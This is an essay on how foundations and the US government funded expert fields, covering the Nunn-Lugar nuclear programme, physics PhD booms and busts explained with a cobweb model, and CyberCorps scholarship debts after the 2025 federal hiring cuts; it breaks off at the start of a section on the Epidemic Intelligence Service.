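In August 1991, eighteen years after the Ford Foundation's first grants, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup failed, but the Soviet Union was clearly breaking up, with about 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Arms controllers had studied how two stable governments might limit their weapons, and had not expected this kind of crisis. Soon after the coup, Sam Nunn, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, travelled from an Aspen Institute conference in Budapest to Moscow, where he met Gorbachev. He came home convinced that the United States had to help keep the weapons under central control.

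In *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013), Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, reconstructed what followed, mainly from participants' memoirs, foundation papers, a doctoral dissertation by Sara Kutchesfahani and a case study from the National Defense University.

A week after the coup, Les Aspin, Nunn's counterpart in the House of Representatives, proposed $1 billion in humanitarian aid to the Soviet Union. He and Nunn combined their ideas in a single amendment to the annual defence bill. It would have let the Pentagon use the money for humanitarian aid, for moving, storing and dismantling nuclear and chemical weapons, for converting arms factories, for cleaning up bases, and for housing and retraining officers of the Soviet missile forces. The White House gave it little support. Many members of Congress saw the amendment as charity for an old enemy, and on 13 November Nunn and Aspin withdrew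 it.

Meanwhile the physicist Ashton Carter, who now directed Doty's centre at Harvard, had just completed a study with several colleagues called *Soviet Nuclear Fission*. Carnegie had funded it through the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank to which MacArthur had also given $5 million in 1989. Carter's group argued that the Soviet system for controlling nuclear weapons was already weak and that revolution, secession or civil disorder could break it. Warheads, the material to make them, or people with the necessary knowledge might then end up in dangerous hands. They described specific deficiencies and recommended that the United States pay to secure and destroy the weapons jointly with whatever governments emerged.

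Carter's group could write this quickly because researchers had already done some of the thinking. Carter and John Steinbruner of Brookings had helped edit a long book in 1987 on how governments control their nuclear forces. Since 1989, researchers at Brookings, Harvard and Stanford had been working on "cooperative security", the idea that former enemies should reduce nuclear dangers together. But they lacked a way into Congress, and Carter later said they "had the study but not yet the audience".

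On 19 November, six days after the amendment failed, Hamburg brought Carter, Steinbruner and William Perry of Stanford to meet Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana. Carter presented the study. The senators' aides were working on a similar plan, and three of them stayed after the meeting to draft a bill with Carter. On 21 November Carter repeated his briefing at a breakfast for 16 senators. Nunn and Lugar published an article in the *Washington Post* the next day, and on 25 November the Senate passed their amendment by 86 votes to 8.

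The Senate had voted for $500 million, but Congress ultimately let the Pentagon transfer $400 million from its other accounts. President Bush signed the act on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved.

The experts then worked on the programme themselves. In March 1992 Carter, Perry and Hamburg toured Russia and Ukraine with Nunn, Lugar and two other senators, at Carnegie's expense. When Bill Clinton became president in 1993, Carter joined the Pentagon as an assistant secretary responsible for the programme. Perry joined as deputy secretary and became secretary of defence a year later.

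### What the money bought

By December 2009, according to figures from Lugar that Soskis reproduces, the programme had dismantled or eliminated:

- 7,514 nuclear warheads
- 768 intercontinental missiles and 498 of their launch sites
- 651 submarine-launched missiles and 32 nuclear submarines
- 155 bombers
- 960 metric tons of chemical weapons

By the end of 1996, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had given up the Soviet weapons they inherited. In 1994 the programme removed 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan, enough for 20 to 30 bombs, according to the Carnegie Corporation.

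In its first few years the programme looked much less impressive. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued in the mid-1990s that the programme had become a Pentagon bureaucracy that had achieved very little, and that Congress should stop funding it. It said projects such as defence conversion and housing for officers had little to do with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Congress had added both after the 1992 tour that Carnegie paid for, so the experts and their funders bear some responsibility for the spending that critics liked least.

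The later tally answers the complaint that the programme destroyed hardly anything. Cato also objected that American aid eased the Russian army's budget and so helped to pay for the war in Chechnya and for new weapons. This is harder to settle, because it is true only if Russia would otherwise have spent its own money on dismantling old weapons. In the early 1990s Soviet and then Russian officials said they couldn't afford to. If so, most of the aid paid for work that would not otherwise have happened. But Russia had its own reasons to scrap ageing missiles eventually, so some of the later aid probably did replace Russian spending.

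Funders have also overstated their influence. Kennette Benedict, who ran MacArthur's peace programme from 1987 to 2005, credits the people it supported with helping to cut the world's stock of warheads from 68,000 to about 12,700. The 7,514 warheads in Lugar's tally are about 14% of that reduction. The United States and Russia retired most of the rest under their own policies and treaties, and foundation-funded experts were only one of many influences on these.

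### Would Congress have acted anyway?

The Belfer Center calls the Nunn–Lugar Act "a direct result of our work". Carnegie and MacArthur also claim a share of the credit. Their best evidence is how quickly the Senate changed its mind. An amendment failed on 13 November, and one with many of the same provisions passed twelve days later, after Carter had briefed the senators. Nunn and Lugar said this was the most abrupt change of opinion they had seen in the Senate. Soskis notes that people who credit the experts treat the failed amendment as the control in an experiment.

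It is a poor control because so much else changed in those twelve days. Nunn now had a Republican partner. The new bill dropped most of the general aid, concentrated on weapons and halved the funding in Aspin's original proposal. Congress was about to adjourn for the year, so senators who wanted to act had to do so at once. There is also no earlier vote to compare. Soskis mentions senators who changed their votes, but according to the accounts he quotes, Nunn and Aspin withdrew their amendment. Carter and Perry admit that some senators at the breakfast offered their support for reasons that had little to do with Soviet weapons. Nunn swore Carter to secrecy about the bargaining.

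Nunn also knew about the danger without Harvard's help, and had been warning about it since August. His aides and Lugar's had begun their own plan before they heard from Carter. Between late October and 15 November, four Soviet visitors also came to Washington to ask for help in storing and dismantling the weapons. One of them, Viktor Mikhailov, the deputy minister of atomic energy, told a group of senators that his country lacked both the facilities and the money. Lugar later suggested that warnings from Russian leaders had brought about the act, and an American arms control expert told Kutchesfahani that none of it would have happened without the Russians.

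However, the visitors weaken the argument for crediting the foundations less than they seem to. Two of them, Sergey Rogov and Andrey Kokoshin, came from a Moscow institute whose researchers were collaborating with Brookings, Harvard and Stanford on cooperative security, with Carnegie funding. American foundations had funded such contacts for years. Kutchesfahani counts the Soviet visitors as members of the same epistemic community as Carter and Perry, and dates its emergence to the five months after the coup. If she is right about the date, the case supports Peter Haas's suggestion that such communities appear when governments need them. But most of the members had already known one another, and the subject, for years.

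Someone who had worked at the Harvard centre and later joined the National Security Council gave Kutchesfahani a more modest account. He thought that Congress might have had little to put in the bill without the study, that the scholars could never have made law without Nunn, Lugar and Aspin, and that the two groups might not have connected if they had not already known each other. Soskis similarly thinks that Nunn might have got a comparable law through by himself, but almost certainly not as fast, and that the delay could have left nuclear material unsecured.

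It is uncertain how much a delay would have mattered. If the Senate had not acted in November, its next opportunity would have been in 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up. But the Pentagon was slow to spend the money, as Cato complained, so a law passed in the spring might have led to the destruction of nearly as many weapons. The early vote may have mattered more as a signal to the governments in Kyiv and Minsk, which were deciding what to do with the weapons they had inherited.

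The case for Ford's original programme is weaker than the case for Carnegie's later grants. Perry already knew the subject from running research and engineering at the Pentagon in the late 1970s, and Stanford gave him a place to keep working on it between government jobs. Only a handful of the several hundred people the centres had supported by November 1991 took part in that month's events. But nobody could have identified them in 1973, and without a permanent centre Carter would probably have had fewer colleagues and less time to write the study.

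### Managing arsenals or abolishing them

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell and a member of its peace programme, makes the more basic objection that foundations supported arms control as a conservative alternative to disarmament. The agreements of the 1970s limited the arms race but did not stop it, and both sides accumulated tens of thousands of weapons during the negotiations. On this view, the centres trained people to manage the arsenals and made it respectable to keep them.

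His best evidence comes from the funders' decisions. In 2015 two scholars, Judith Reppy and Catherine Kelleher, asked MacArthur to continue a project on eliminating nuclear weapons. MacArthur's staff told them to work instead on stability at low numbers of weapons. In 2022 MacArthur did decide to fund a network to rethink nuclear deterrence, but it chose Harvard's Managing the Atom project, which had already received more than $20 million from the foundation for work that mostly took deterrence for granted.

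There are counterexamples. In 2007 Perry and Nunn joined former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and George Shultz in calling for a world free of nuclear weapons, and several Stanford scholars have worked towards that aim since. Reppy and Kelleher's own project began with a Carnegie grant. The Nunn–Lugar programme destroyed thousands of weapons without requiring anyone to accept abolition first.

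Evangelista is probably right that foundations steered the field towards proposals that officials might accept, but it is less clear that this was a mistake. Eighty-six senators voted for the Nunn–Lugar amendment because its sponsors presented it as protection for Americans. Senators would hardly have listened to Carter if he had asked them to give up their own country's weapons. The drawback was that few people were studying how abolition might work when President Obama endorsed the goal in 2009.

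### After the Cold War

Most foundations lost interest in nuclear weapons soon after their greatest success. Ford turned to education and social justice in the United States. MacArthur stayed in the field but broadened its programme to cover migration, refugees and the environment. It ended its institutional grants to Cornell after about 25 years.

Ford had foreseen that this might happen. In December 1978 it offered Cornell $500,000 towards a permanent endowment, provided the university added $250,000 of its own and gave the programme a further $30,000 a year, an amount that would rise over time. Cornell accepted and created the endowment, but according to Evangelista it never paid the annual supplement, which would be worth nearly $150,000 a year in 2025 prices. Cornell's president had also promised Bundy that the university would look for more endowment money. In 1983 Robert Barker, a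 Cornell vice-president, wrote in a memorandum that the university had not done so and might be "delinquent". Evangelista is not a neutral source, since he has pressed Cornell to pay, most recently in 2016, but Barker was a senior administrator with no obvious reason to exaggerate the university's debts.

Ford never enforced the agreement. Its priorities had changed, and the people who remembered the terms had left. MacArthur had a similar experience after 2002, when it offered to fund the first few years of university posts for scientists working on security, provided the universities kept the posts afterwards. It wanted to create new posts, and Cornell did create one, but many universities used the money for posts they already had.

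The better-endowed centres survived by changing their subject. Stanford's centre replaced "arms control" with "cooperation" in its name in 1998 and moved into civil wars and peacekeeping, then terrorism, and later cybersecurity, migration and public health. Harvard's centre became a source of advice on terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and later helped a New Orleans neighbourhood rebuild after Hurricane Katrina. An endowment can keep a centre open for decades, but its staff tend to follow current demand, so the centre may lose the expertise the donor paid for.

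New funders had their own aims. In 2008 the Pentagon set up the Minerva Research Initiative, which gave social scientists $15 million to $20 million in a typical year. The political scientist Jason Lyall used a Minerva grant to study air strikes in Afghanistan and found that they led to more insurgent attacks nearby. After one presentation, some audience members noticed how predictable those attacks were and asked him to run his analysis in nearly real time so that the air force could use it to choose targets, but he declined. Foundations set up by the libertarian brothers Charles and David Koch, who opposed American military intervention, spent about $25 million on university security centres between 2015 and 2019. Harvard and MIT accepted a joint grant, but the committee running Cornell's programme decided not to apply.

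### MacArthur's bet and its exit

MacArthur returned to nuclear weapons with Nuclear Challenges, a programme on which it spent roughly $100 million between 2015 and 2020. It was one of the foundation's "big bets", large programmes with a deadline. MacArthur wanted a more stable system of nuclear agreements by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on the materials used in weapons by 2030. Both targets were ambitious and depended heavily on what governments did.

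MacArthur hired the consultancy ORS Impact to evaluate the programme. ORS Impact gathered evidence in 2019 and 2020 for its report, *Nuclear Challenges* (2020), which MacArthur published in early 2021. The summary in MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* says that grantees had done much to reduce the risk from nuclear weapons. They had developed credible policies, contributed to small cuts in the production and storage of nuclear material, and kept channels between governments open. But the evaluators saw no "line of sight" from this work to the programme's goals. They were assessing MacArthur's strategy, not the nuclear field as a whole.

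The MacArthur Foundation blamed the Trump administration for much of this in *Impactful Grantees and Political Conditions*. The United States had withdrawn from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and the Open Skies agreement on surveillance flights in 2020. People in the field also pointed to changes inside the foundation. It had a new president, and its lead nuclear officer had left for another job, so the programme had few defenders when the board reviewed it.

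In 2021 MacArthur announced that it would leave the field, and it made about $30 million in final grants before stopping at the end of 2023. Michael Krepon, a veteran arms control analyst, complained in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that the timing was bad because relations between Washington, Moscow and Beijing were strained. The foundation had concluded that political conditions made progress impossible for the time being, but Krepon had a point, because an expert community needs support to get through such periods.

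For the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), consultants followed the foundation's exit from the nuclear field for 20 months and interviewed 68 people. By then MacArthur was the largest foundation still in the field. It gave $12.8 million of its final grants to ten established organisations to help them find other funders, and nearly half raised at least some replacement money. It spent another $5.5 million on bringing in new people. A few grantees observed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because funding was short and working conditions were poor. The same people had led the field for decades, and newcomers found it hard to establish themselves.

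One would expect a field to shrink this way. Senior experts with permanent posts stay on, so outsiders notice little change at first, while the people who would have replaced them go into other work. The evaluators also found that the organisations lacked a shared identity and had built little public support for their aims, which left them with few allies when their main funder withdrew.

The national figures suggest that the decline began before MacArthur left. Foundations and other donors gave $83.7 million for nuclear issues in 2018 and $27.2 million in 2021. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* gives these figures and credits them to the Peace and Security Funding Map database. Comparing single years requires some caution because a few large grants can swell one year's total. The total for 2016 was only $45.9 million.

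### The field in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the two governments had already used the only extension the treaty allowed. New START resulted partly from earlier investment in experts. Its chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, ran the Moscow office of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, from 2006 to 2008. She and her colleagues there worked on the next stage of arms reduction before either government was ready to negotiate it.

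Presidents left some of the treaties against the advice of most arms controllers, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine made new talks much harder. A shortage of experts did not end the treaties, but fewer experts may now be available if talks resume. *The Future of Security Studies* (Peach and Poulin, 2026) summarises a meeting on the field's future held by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in December 2025. Participants said that many scholars understood nuclear weapons during the Cold War, that their number fell in the early 2000s as students turned to studying terrorism, and that too few remain now that the weapons are central to world politics again. They also described a loss of staff and capacity within the US government. These were participants' impressions, and the summary contains no supporting headcount.

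The field is again struggling to train successors, as it was in Doty and Bundy's time, but for a different reason. In 1973 universities had barely begun to train them. By 2026 they had centres, journals and courses, but much less money to bring young researchers into them. The Stanton Foundation, another important funder of nuclear research, has closed, and the Pentagon ended the Minerva programme in 2025, although the government has since restored some other research grants. Peach and Poulin stress the loss of postdoctoral posts, in which researchers deepen their expertise and learn how to make it useful to policymakers.

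The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a new source of money, recently awarded $5.4 million to twelve of the 500 projects that applied. Some applicants were no doubt established researchers looking to replace MacArthur funding, but the number of applications suggests that many people still want to work on nuclear weapons, and that the field is short of experts mainly because so few funders will pay for them.

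## Physicists and cybersecurity scholars trained for jobs that did not last

Foundations paid for a few hundred arms control experts, while the American government recruited thousands of physicists because it expected to need them throughout a long contest with the Soviet Union. In December 1950, during the Korean War, Commissioner Smyth of the Atomic Energy Commission told a scientific audience that the country had to plan for the next two decades as well as the coming months.

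Physics was already growing fast. David Kaiser, a historian of physics at MIT, calculates in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (2012) that at the pace of the 1930s, the annual number of new American physics doctorates would have taken 18 years to double. Between 1945 and 1951 it doubled every 1.7 years. The armed forces paid for nearly all of this growth, providing 96% of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954, according to Kaiser's lecture *Cold War Classroom* (2020).

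### A misleading count of Soviet graduates

Between 1955 and 1961 two Russian émigrés, Nicholas DeWitt at Harvard and Alexander Korol at MIT, published three long reports on how the Soviet Union trained its scientists and engineers. The CIA secretly funded both men's research centres. DeWitt's tables seemed to show that Soviet institutions produced two to three times as many science and engineering graduates a year as American ones. Both men warned readers about such comparisons, because the two countries' degrees weren't equivalent, standards at some Soviet institutions were doubtful, and many of the students were taking correspondence courses with no laboratory work. Korol refused to print the two sets of figures side by side.

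Officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission repeated the ratio without the warnings, and newspapers put it on their front pages. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, physicists began citing the ratio too. Isidor Rabi, who knew President Eisenhower from Columbia, urged him to use Sputnik as a reason to train more scientists. Hans Bethe quoted the ratio in radio talks, although his handwritten notes show that he didn't know where it came from.

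The ratio was nearly worthless as evidence about physicists. According to Kaiser, it held only for engineering, agriculture and health combined, without science and mathematics. Including science and mathematics and excluding agriculture and health shrank the Soviet advantage by a factor of ten. In physics, DeWitt's own tables gave the United States a lead of two to one. Anyone could have found this in the published reports.

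Congress passed the National Defense Education Act in September 1958, with about $1 billion for subjects it considered important to defence. In its first four years the act paid for 7,000 graduate fellowships, or 1,750 a year. American universities were then awarding only about 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined. The number of universities awarding physics doctorates rose from 52 in 1950 to 148 in 1970.

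Kaiser doesn't accuse the physicists of dishonesty. Lobbying for their profession was part of their job, and more money for education is not a bad thing. But the Soviet threat alone does not explain the size of the expansion. Britain faced the same threat and was building its own nuclear weapons, yet in the decade after Sputnik its physics doctorates grew no faster than its doctorates overall.

### From a shortage of physicists to a shortage of jobs

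Forecasters disagreed about what would happen next. A history published by Optica, a society for optical scientists, mentions a 1964 report that predicted a shortage of physicists would cause a crisis in physics by 1970. In 1965 Allan Cartter predicted that by 1968 American universities would be producing more PhDs, across all subjects, than they needed for their own growth. By June 1970, when Gruner (1970) reprinted Cartter's graph in *Physics Today*, it was clear that Cartter had been right.

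Until the mid-1960s, more employers than applicants registered with the American Institute of Physics (AIP) placement service. At the American Physical Society's 1968 meeting, nearly 1,000 people competed for 253 advertised jobs. Two years later there were 1,010 applicants for 63 jobs, and in 1971 there were 1,053 for 53. H. William Koch wrote for the AIP in *On physics and employment of physicists in 1970* (1971) that the market had become "abruptly dismal".

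Several things had gone wrong. Pentagon auditors doubted that basic research on campuses was worth its cost, while students protesting against the Vietnam War wanted the Pentagon off campus. The government stopped exempting graduate students from the draft. Stagflation and better relations with Moscow then led to cuts in defence and education spending.

A slowdown in university growth was enough to cause most of the job shortage. As a made-up example, suppose universities employ 1,000 physicists, 3% retire each year and departments grow by 10% a year. Universities then need 130 new physicists a year. If growth stops, they need only 30, even though nobody has lost a job. Much of the demand for physicists during the boom had come from departments hiring them to teach more physicists.

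Historians had no equivalent of the Soviet manpower scare, but 2,481 of them applied for 188 posts at about the same time. The scare therefore can't have caused the whole glut, although Kaiser thinks that history had grown partly because the scare helped to expand universities generally. Physics did fall further than other subjects, with annual doctorates dropping by 47% from their peak in the early 1970s to 1980, compared with 39% in history and 8% across all fields.

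Physicists did not suffer mass unemployment, despite the figure of twenty applicants per job. Many jobs never appeared on the register at a meeting. Physics Today reported in 1993 that up to 20% of the new physics PhDs of 1970–72 had no job offer when they graduated, but only 2% were unemployed six months later. About half of those who found work had permanent jobs. The rest had temporary postdoctoral fellowships, so some had only postponed the problem of finding a permanent job.

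Older physicists often had a harder time. Europhysics News (1971) reported that staff at the national laboratories and university teachers without tenure had to look for new posts in 1970. The AIP surveyed experienced PhDs who had used its placement service that year. Of the 202 who replied, only 60% were making extensive use of their physics, and close to 40% had left the physics community. Time's *Graduates and Jobs* described one PhD who was teaching the only physics course at a high school in Dayton, Texas, a town of 3,000 people. Fifteen PhDs had applied for the post.

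The boom may also have made its graduates harder to employ elsewhere. In 1928 Berkeley expected its doctoral students to know all of physics reasonably well. After the war, few departments expected this, because the subject had grown too large and they had too many students to examine. *Supply and demand for physicists* (Strassenburg, 1970) records complaints from industrial employers that new PhDs were overspecialised and looked down on applied research.

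### The cobweb model

The standard economic explanation for such swings is the cobweb model, in which students respond to current salaries but graduate years later. Economists including Richard Freeman, who wrote *The Market for College-Trained Manpower* (1971), have long applied it to graduates.

Let *N*(t) be the number of people who graduate and find work in year *t*, *w*(t) their starting salary in thousands of dollars, and *L* the length of training. The simplest version has two equations:

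- Demand: *N*(t) = *a* − *b* × *w*(t). Employers hire fewer people when salaries are higher.
- Supply: *N*(t) = *c* + *d* × *w*(t − *L*). The number of graduates depends on the salary when they enrolled.

The salary adjusts each year until employers hire everyone who graduates. It stops changing only at the balance point *E* = (*a* − *c*) / (*b* + *d*). Combining the equations shows what happens at any other salary:

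*w*(t) − *E* = −(*d*/*b*) × [*w*(t − *L*) − *E*]

The minus sign makes the salary overshoot. If it was too high when students enrolled, it will be too low when they graduate.

Take *a* = 2,000, *b* = 10, *c* = 200 and *d* = 8, with five years of training. The market balances at 1,000 graduates a year, each earning $100,000. Then a government launches a large programme that raises *a* to 2,450. The new balance is 1,200 graduates at $125,000, but the market takes a long time to reach it:

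| Year | Graduates | Starting salary | Salary that attracted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $145,000 | $100,000 |
| 5 | 1,360 | $109,000 | $145,000 |
| 10 | 1,072 | $137,800 | $109,000 |
| 15 | 1,302 | $114,800 | $137,800 |
| 20 | 1,118 | $133,200 | $114,800 |

In year 0 employers want more people, but the only graduates available are those who enrolled before the programme began, so the salary jumps. The high salary attracts a large class, which graduates into a poor job market in year 5. That market deters new students, and by year 10 employers are short of graduates again. Each row of the table also holds for the following four years, because the classes graduating in those years enrolled at the same salary. On a graph of salaries against graduates, the path forms a cobweb around the balance point.

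In this example each swing is 80% as large as the one before, because *d*/*b* is 0.8. If students responded to pay more strongly than employers did, *d*/*b* would exceed 1 and the swings would grow without limit. Swings in real labour markets don't grow this way, so the model must leave something out.

Its weakest assumption is that students never learn. If students in year 0 understand the cycle, they expect a salary of $125,000 in year 5, and 1,200 enrol. The market then reaches its new balance after one round and stays there. But if the government unexpectedly ends its programme in year 5, even these graduates earn only $80,000. If 1,360 students had instead enrolled because of the $145,000 salary, they would earn $64,000, less than half that amount.

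Starting salaries rarely fall that far, because employers prefer to hire fewer people. If employers still pay at least $100,000 after the programme ends, they hire 1,000 of the 1,360 graduates, and the other 360 have to look elsewhere. That is closer to what happened to physicists. The model also leaves out fellowships, which can fill a department even when salaries are unattractive, and people who move in from other subjects or countries.

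Economists have tried to repair the model, for instance by assuming that students respond to projected future pay. But according to a National Research Council panel that Kaiser quotes, nobody had produced an accurate forecast of supply and demand for scientists and engineers since attempts began in the 1950s. Kaiser prefers to compare physics to a speculative bubble, in which hype attracts money and the money seems to confirm the hype. The bubble describes the Sputnik years better, since Congress acted on a false statistic about Soviet graduates and salaries had little to do with it. The cobweb is more useful for explaining why a field can keep producing too many people for years after the first bad news, since someone who started a doctorate in 1966, when jobs were plentiful, finished around 1971.

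### The second physics boom

The demographer Michael Teitelbaum describes the history of the American scientific workforce as repeated cycles of alarm, boom and bust. Physics soon went through another. In the 1980s President Reagan raised defence spending and launched a missile defence programme, while American politicians worried about competition from Japan. Physics enrolments nearly returned to their peak of the late 1960s. From 1986 the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF) warned of a shortage, which the agency projected would reach 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010.

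The NSF's analysts had projected the supply of scientists and ignored demand. Few people objected publicly until the Soviet Union collapsed and defence money shrank. In Physics Today (1992), the head of the AIP's placement service called the fall in jobs the worst she had seen since arriving in 1978. Weapons laboratories, which had hired any good physicist they came across, began hiring only for specific jobs. Congress held angry hearings, and the NSF lost the division that had made the forecast. By 2002 annual physics doctorates were 26% below their 1990s peak.

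The forecasters had less excuse for being wrong in the second cycle than in the first. Nobody in 1958 had seen a bust in physics on this scale, but by 1986 many of the professors training the new students had lived through one.

### Scholarships that can turn into loans

The American government was more cautious when it trained cybersecurity specialists. It paid for their degrees in return for a promise to work in government, rather than training them and hoping that somebody would hire them. The programme, CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service, grew out of a 1998 presidential directive and began in 2000. The NSF runs it with the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. Students receive tuition and a stipend for up to three years, complete a government internship, and then work in government for as long as they held the scholarship.

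Mark Montgomery, who worked on legislation for the programme, estimates in CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them* that it has had 4,000 to 5,000 participants. Agencies liked the internships, which let them judge students and process their security clearances before hiring them. Nick Leiserson, a former congressional aide, told CyberScoop that finding government work was not a real concern for graduates before 2025.

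The law, as summarised in a 2023 rule on GovInfo, requires the programme to place at least 70% of its scholars in federal executive agencies. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the professors who ran the programme on campuses wanted the government to consider measures of success other than placing every graduate in a federal job. They also wanted the government to address slow security clearances and uncertain hiring.

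Graduates have 18 months to find a post that OPM approves. If they don't, they must repay the scholarship or it becomes a federal loan, with interest running from the date of the award, according to the version of the rule in the Federal Register. Someone who took a three-year scholarship and then searched for 18 months could owe four and a half years of interest on the first payments they received. Work for a government contractor doesn't count towards the obligation, even if it involves defending a government network.

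### What happened when the government stopped hiring

In 2025 the Trump administration set out to shrink the federal workforce. According to Pew Research Center figures reported in Black Engineer's *New Hiring Initiatives Target Early-Career Talent*, the workforce fell by 10.3% that year, and 116,912 people joined it, 55.6% fewer than in 2024.

In February, agencies including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services began withdrawing job offers to CyberCorps students. Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025) reports that organisers also cancelled the annual January career fair, which scholars had been required to attend, and that many of the officials who had mentored interns lost their jobs or left. In July the administrators emailed scholars suggesting that they "get creative" in their search. One Indiana University student, who already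 owed more than $100,000 for a first degree, faced another $150,000 in debt. About 250 scholars organised privately, and many sought legal help to get out of their contracts.

State and local governments had few openings, and CyberCorps lets only a small share of its graduates work there. The White House meanwhile proposed cutting the programme's funding by 65% for fiscal 2026.

In November 2025 an OPM spokeswoman responded that the agency would work with the NSF on a "mass deferment" of the deadlines once that autumn's government shutdown ended, according to CyberScoop's *OPM plans to give CyberCorps members more time to find jobs*. She added that no scholars had yet been sent to repayment. The extra time would help, but an organiser of the student group pointed out that the hiring freeze would remain. In December reporters were still asking OPM about the status of the deferment, according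 to Route Fifty's *CISA opens 100 applications for CyberCorps students* (2025).

The jobs were slower to appear. That month the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the defence of civilian government networks, offered 100 paid summer internships to CyberCorps students. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA cancels CyberCorps summer internship hiring amid DHS shutdown* (2026) reported that the agency cancelled them in April 2026 because its parent department had run out of funding. CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse* described a growing backlog of graduates without posts. The internships would not have cleared that backlog, because those graduates needed permanent jobs.

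The NSF renamed and expanded the programme in July 2026, within months of the government cancelling internships for existing scholars. MeriTalk's *NSF Announces First CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service Awards* lists 14 colleges and universities that will train students in both artificial intelligence and cybersecurity, under much the same service terms. Students at two of them, the New Jersey Institute of Technology and the University of Central Florida, were among those who complained to reporters in 2025.

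It did so while still complaining of a shortage. A Defense Department official said in 2025 that the department lacked more than 20,000 cybersecurity staff, according to IT Brew's *Department of Defense internship program for cyber pros aims to correct balance*. In July 2026 the department launched an apprenticeship that pays $22,584 a year, far below what private firms pay interns. Graham (2026), in *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*, reports that the department soon had to stop taking applications. Shortages and surpluses can evidently exist together, because an agency may badly need experienced staff but have no money, permission or supervisors to take on beginners. The number of vacancies is therefore a poor guide to how many students to recruit.

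### Is a surplus of experts a waste?

One defence of these programmes is that most of the physicists who left the field found skilled work. In 1986 Porter and Czujko of the American Institute of Physics counted about 30,000 physics PhDs working in the United States. Only 60% worked directly in physics, but most of the others worked in related areas of science and engineering. Employers outside physics gained people who could build instruments and handle difficult mathematics, and much of the public investment in their training kept its value after physics jobs collapsed.

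The figures don't show whether those people were better off than if they had trained for their eventual jobs from the start, and a doctorate is an expensive way to become an engineer. Grodzins found in *Where Have All the Physicists Gone?* that about as many PhDs worked in physics in 1973 as in 1968. Universities had awarded roughly 7,500 physics doctorates in the meantime, so the later recruits had done little more than replace people who left.

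The other defence is that spare experts form a reserve, which makes most sense for dangers that arrive faster than new experts can be trained. The government had set up a national register of scientists in the early 1950s so that it could mobilise them in a war. But reserve experts have to stay in practice, and a physicist who has taught high school for ten years may not be much use to a weapons laboratory. When defence money returned in the 1980s, universities trained another large generation of students. Some of the displaced physicists may have come back too, but they clearly didn't remove the demand for new ones.

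Cybersecurity is better suited to a reserve, because banks and software companies need many of the same skills. CyberCorps graduates who spend five years defending a bank's network will probably be more useful in a national emergency than they were at graduation. But the scholarship's terms treat that job as a failure to serve and charge them for it. If the government wanted a reserve, it could let graduates in such jobs postpone the debt as long as they remained available.

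In physics, taxpayers paid for much of the training, and the recruits lost years and sometimes careers, but those who had held fellowships did not have to repay them. CyberCorps moved more of the risk onto its students, who depend on the government for both the scholarship and the job that cancels the debt. If an agency withdraws an offer for reasons unrelated to the student, the student can end up owing the government for the degree. This is a strange way to share the risk of a bad forecast, since only the government controls its hiring.

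Some of the scholars have suggested that each scholarship come with a guaranteed job, or that the government cancel the debt when there are no jobs to fill. Cancelling the debts would be fairly cheap. If all 250 or so members of the student group owed $150,000, which is probably too high an average, it would cost $37.5 million. If the terms stay as they are, the programme could lose recruits. Professors have to recommend students for CyberCorps, and a former White House official quoted in Route Fifty warned that they may become reluctant to do so if they see a high risk that it will turn out badly for the students.

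## The Epidemic Intelligence Service: a corps founded on a threat that did not come

The American government also trained disease investigators for a Cold War emergency, but it had real work for them as soon as they arrived. The Epidemic Intelligence Service is a two-year programme at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. It teaches epidemiology, the study of how diseases spread through populations, by sending doctors and other health professionals to investigate outbreaks. Alexander Langmuir founded it in 1951 at what was then the Communicable Disease Center. He won support for it by warning of germ attacks on American cities, but the Soviet attack he had in mind never came.

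### Two recruits in a year

Langmuir left Johns Hopkins University in 1949 to become the CDC's first chief epidemiologist. He needed staff, but there were hardly any epidemiologists to hire. After a year of intensive recruiting, he had found two young physicians who were interested but "totally untrained", as he recalled in *The Epidemic Intelligence Service of the Center for Disease Control* (Langmuir, 1980).

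He also had to fight for the right to investigate epidemics with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had been investigating them in America for half a century. Under its charter, the CDC was to help the states control disease. When its officials asked whether the NIH would answer every state's request for help, the reply was "Certainly not. Only the interesting ones." The two agencies agreed to consult each other before sending anyone, and the CDC was soon answering nearly all the requests.

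Fear of a biological attack got Langmuir's training programme approved, though accounts of how this happened differ slightly. Hamilton, then head of the service, wrote in *The Epidemic Intelligence Service* (2006) that Langmuir first asked for money to train epidemiologists and failed to get it. Langmuir then argued that the country needed them to detect a secret biological attack, and Congress funded the training. Langmuir remembered no such failure. He said that everyone accepted his argument about biological warfare, and that the money came from budgets for particular diseases because none was set aside for training.

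### Langmuir's case for preparing

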